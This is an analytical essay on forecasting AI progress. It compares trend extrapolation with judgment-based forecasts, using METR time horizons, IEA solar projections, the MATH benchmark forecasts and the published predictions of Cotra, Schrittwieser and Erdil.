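The published doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, looks far more certain than the five-year band. Extending both ends of that interval for five years gives forecasts 44 times apart, while the ends of the band are about 15,000 times apart. The published interval comes from resampling the benchmark's tasks, so it reflects uncertainty about the choice of tasks but not about how AI development may change over the next five years.

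More than 60% of the estimated variance comes from a single three-month gap in 2024, when the horizon jumped from 1.9 to 6.2 hours with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The width of the band therefore depends heavily on how often such jumps occur, and one example is too few to estimate that well. Measurement noise also inflates σ, which makes the band too wide. But if squared errors are really twice what the formula gives, the one-year factor rises from 4.4 to about 8.

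### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

Forecasters who distrust a trend can do worse than those who extend it. In 2009, the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had about 1,900 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

The IEA's projection implied that capacity would grow 1.12× per year, although it had grown about 1.4× per year over the previous decade. At the projected rate, capacity would have reached about 125 gigawatts by 2024, a fifteenth of the actual figure. Extending the old trend would have come much closer, giving about 3,600 gigawatts, roughly twice the actual figure.

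The IEA has said that its scenarios show where existing or announced policies would lead and aren't forecasts. That distinction is fair, but many readers used the scenarios as forecasts. Holding policy fixed also left out a feedback loop in which cheaper solar panels led governments and companies to buy more, which lowered prices further.

Solar power also shows how extrapolation can overshoot. Farmer and Lafond criticized a high-renewables IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. They noted that a simple trend put solar at 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. Solar supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024, so it will probably reach 16% long before 2050. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so reaching 20% of all energy by 2027 would require solar to grow more than tenfold in three years. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned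 that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt found these numbers surprisingly high.

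The best score on the MATH dataset was 50.3% in June 2022 and 69.6% a year later. It was 94.8% by the end of 2024, according to the forecasting question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). The June 2022 score was already far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. Steinhardt had paid a separate team with a strong record to forecast 2026, and they had put only about a 25% chance on a score above 50.3% by that year.

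The size of the first miss was partly luck. Google announced the 50.3% result on the day the question closed, and until then the record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Later scores show that the forecasters had underestimated progress, but one score on one date is a noisy way to grade forecasters.

The forecasters did better on the other benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted a top score of 57% for June 2022, and the best model scored 68%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they predicted, and recognition of deliberately distorted images improved somewhat more slowly.

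In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU results for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

### Forecasts of time horizons

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table projects that rate forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. The first three measurements come from the suite METR introduced in January 2026, and the last comes from its November suite.

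| Model | Forecast | Measured | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.8 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.4 hours | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best models in November 2026 | 9.4 hours | About 40 hours | Not available |

The forecast was below the confidence interval for each of the first three models, and by November it was too low by a factor of about 4. A random walk could plausibly produce a miss this large. With the σ from the WeirdML series and six years of data, the 90% band this far ahead extends by a factor of more than 5 in each direction.

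METR's alternative estimate at the time was a doubling every three to five months, which gives 18 to 120 hours for November 2026. A four-month doubling gives 37 hours. The forecast based on a few recent models was therefore more accurate than the one based on the longer record. Farmer and Lafond found that more years of data usually improve a forecast, but this assumes that the growth rate hasn't changed.

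METR projected in its paper that models would be able to complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, they would reach that point in mid-2027.

Some forecasts were too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite METR then used. A graph for *AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential line on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. In August, a commenter on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, doubted this because GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. The commenter was right, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists GPT-5.2, released in December, at about 66 minutes, with an interval of 32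 to 132 minutes.

#### The 24-hour forecast

On January 14, 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher in case the recent speed-up was real.

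In March, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. She pointed out that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and in Planned Obsolescence she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

With less than a month of 2026 left, the best reported figure is about 40 hours. That is 1.7 times the January forecast of 24 hours, but near the top of its range. The corrected forecast of 100 hours has so far missed by slightly more, since it is 2.5 times the reported figure. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. Still, a forecaster who has just been surprised can easily read too much into one noisy measurement.

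Cotra also made a median prediction of 169 for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 15 points above the record at the time. The record has since risen 20 points to 174, so she predicted three-quarters of the actual gain.

#### Schrittwieser's predictions

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people were again failing to understand an exponential. He predicted, without giving ranges or probabilities, that models would work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026 and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

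In February, Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% reliability passed eight hours, but its horizon at 80% reliability was about 70 minutes. An employer who wanted a full day of reliable work would have called the first prediction wrong at that point.

The second prediction drew on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of the comparisons, so on that test the prediction came true a year early. But the tasks came with clear instructions and most of the necessary files, so the test leaves out much of what makes a job hard. Both predictions got the direction and rough timing right, but they were vague enough that people could disagree about whether they came true.

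### Where extrapolation works

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't yet do, there is in Erdil's view no meaningful trend, and forecasters should instead ask how hard the task is, how much training data exists and what computing resources the human brain needs for it.

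Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts based on the assumption that future AI would be a better version of current AI. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or question answering. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks, that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, and that it would cut their cost by about 15%. Erdil accepts the arithmetic as a forecast for slightly better chatbots, but expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks outside that 20%.

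The alternative method also has a serious weakness: its estimate depends on an upper limit that nobody can check, which makes the estimate hard to improve. To estimate when AI will match people, Erdil assumes that finding good enough algorithms will take between 10³⁰ operations, roughly the most that developers may have used so far, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If the total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, developers will cover three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives them a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model. With an upper limit of 10³⁶, the same reasoning would give 50% before halving.

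The scored forecasts partly support Erdil's rule. Forecasters missed badly on MATH when models could solve only 7% of the problems, and Steinhardt did well once models could solve half. Cotra's predictions for 2025 show a similar pattern. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems on which the best score was about 2% when she made her prediction and jumped to about 24% roughly a week later.

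Time horizons fit the rule less well. Models had been completing short software tasks for years, yet extrapolating METR's long-run trend correctly predicted only the kind of progress. It got the rate wrong and was off by a factor of 4 after 21 months.

New abilities can also arrive later than a trend suggests. AI models did poorly on METR's judgment tasks, so extending the programming trend to research judgment would have overestimated them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Erdil, by contrast, worries mostly about underestimates.

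Careful judgment can predict progress reasonably well even without a trend. In January, Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, so about one should come true if she was well calibrated. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that AI had arguably done one by proving results that might merit a top mathematics journal, though perhaps without being able to write the paper. AI was still far from organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead.

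The rule is hard to apply in advance because it's unclear how much counts as "a little". A score of 7% on MATH could have meant that models had begun to do mathematics or that they had guessed a few easy answers. Several measurements that rise steadily from a low level are a better reason to extrapolate than one score above zero.

### Which trends and forecasts people remember

Even the large hindcasting studies have some selection bias. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, and a technology that failed early rarely has ten years of cost and production records. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They judged improvement from the complete record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis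 on random halves of the remaining 53, but this test can't show how including the missing technologies would have changed the results. Their error formula is therefore best suited to technologies that keep improving, which forecasters can't identify in advance.

Luck alone can produce an impressive record. Suppose 100 trends each have an even chance of continuing in any given year. After five years, about three will have continued every year. People will write about those three, but each still has only an even chance of continuing in the sixth year. Moore's law and METR's chart have better explanations than luck, but they are famous partly because they kept going, while few people remember the trends in clock speed and parameter counts, which didn't last.

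Striking forecasts also get more attention than accurate ones. People often cite the MATH contest as proof that forecasters underestimate AI, but seldom mention that progress on the same contest's image benchmark was slower than predicted. Even a complete list can be skewed by how its milestones were chosen. Cotra notes that she chose hers partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

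The yearly State of AI Report reduces this problem by grading all its past predictions, though its own staff do the grading. Of 57 predictions, it counts 30 as correct, 8 as partly correct and 19 as wrong. It did best on the AI industry and worst on investment and geopolitics. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. That happened, but only after the report had marked the prediction wrong.
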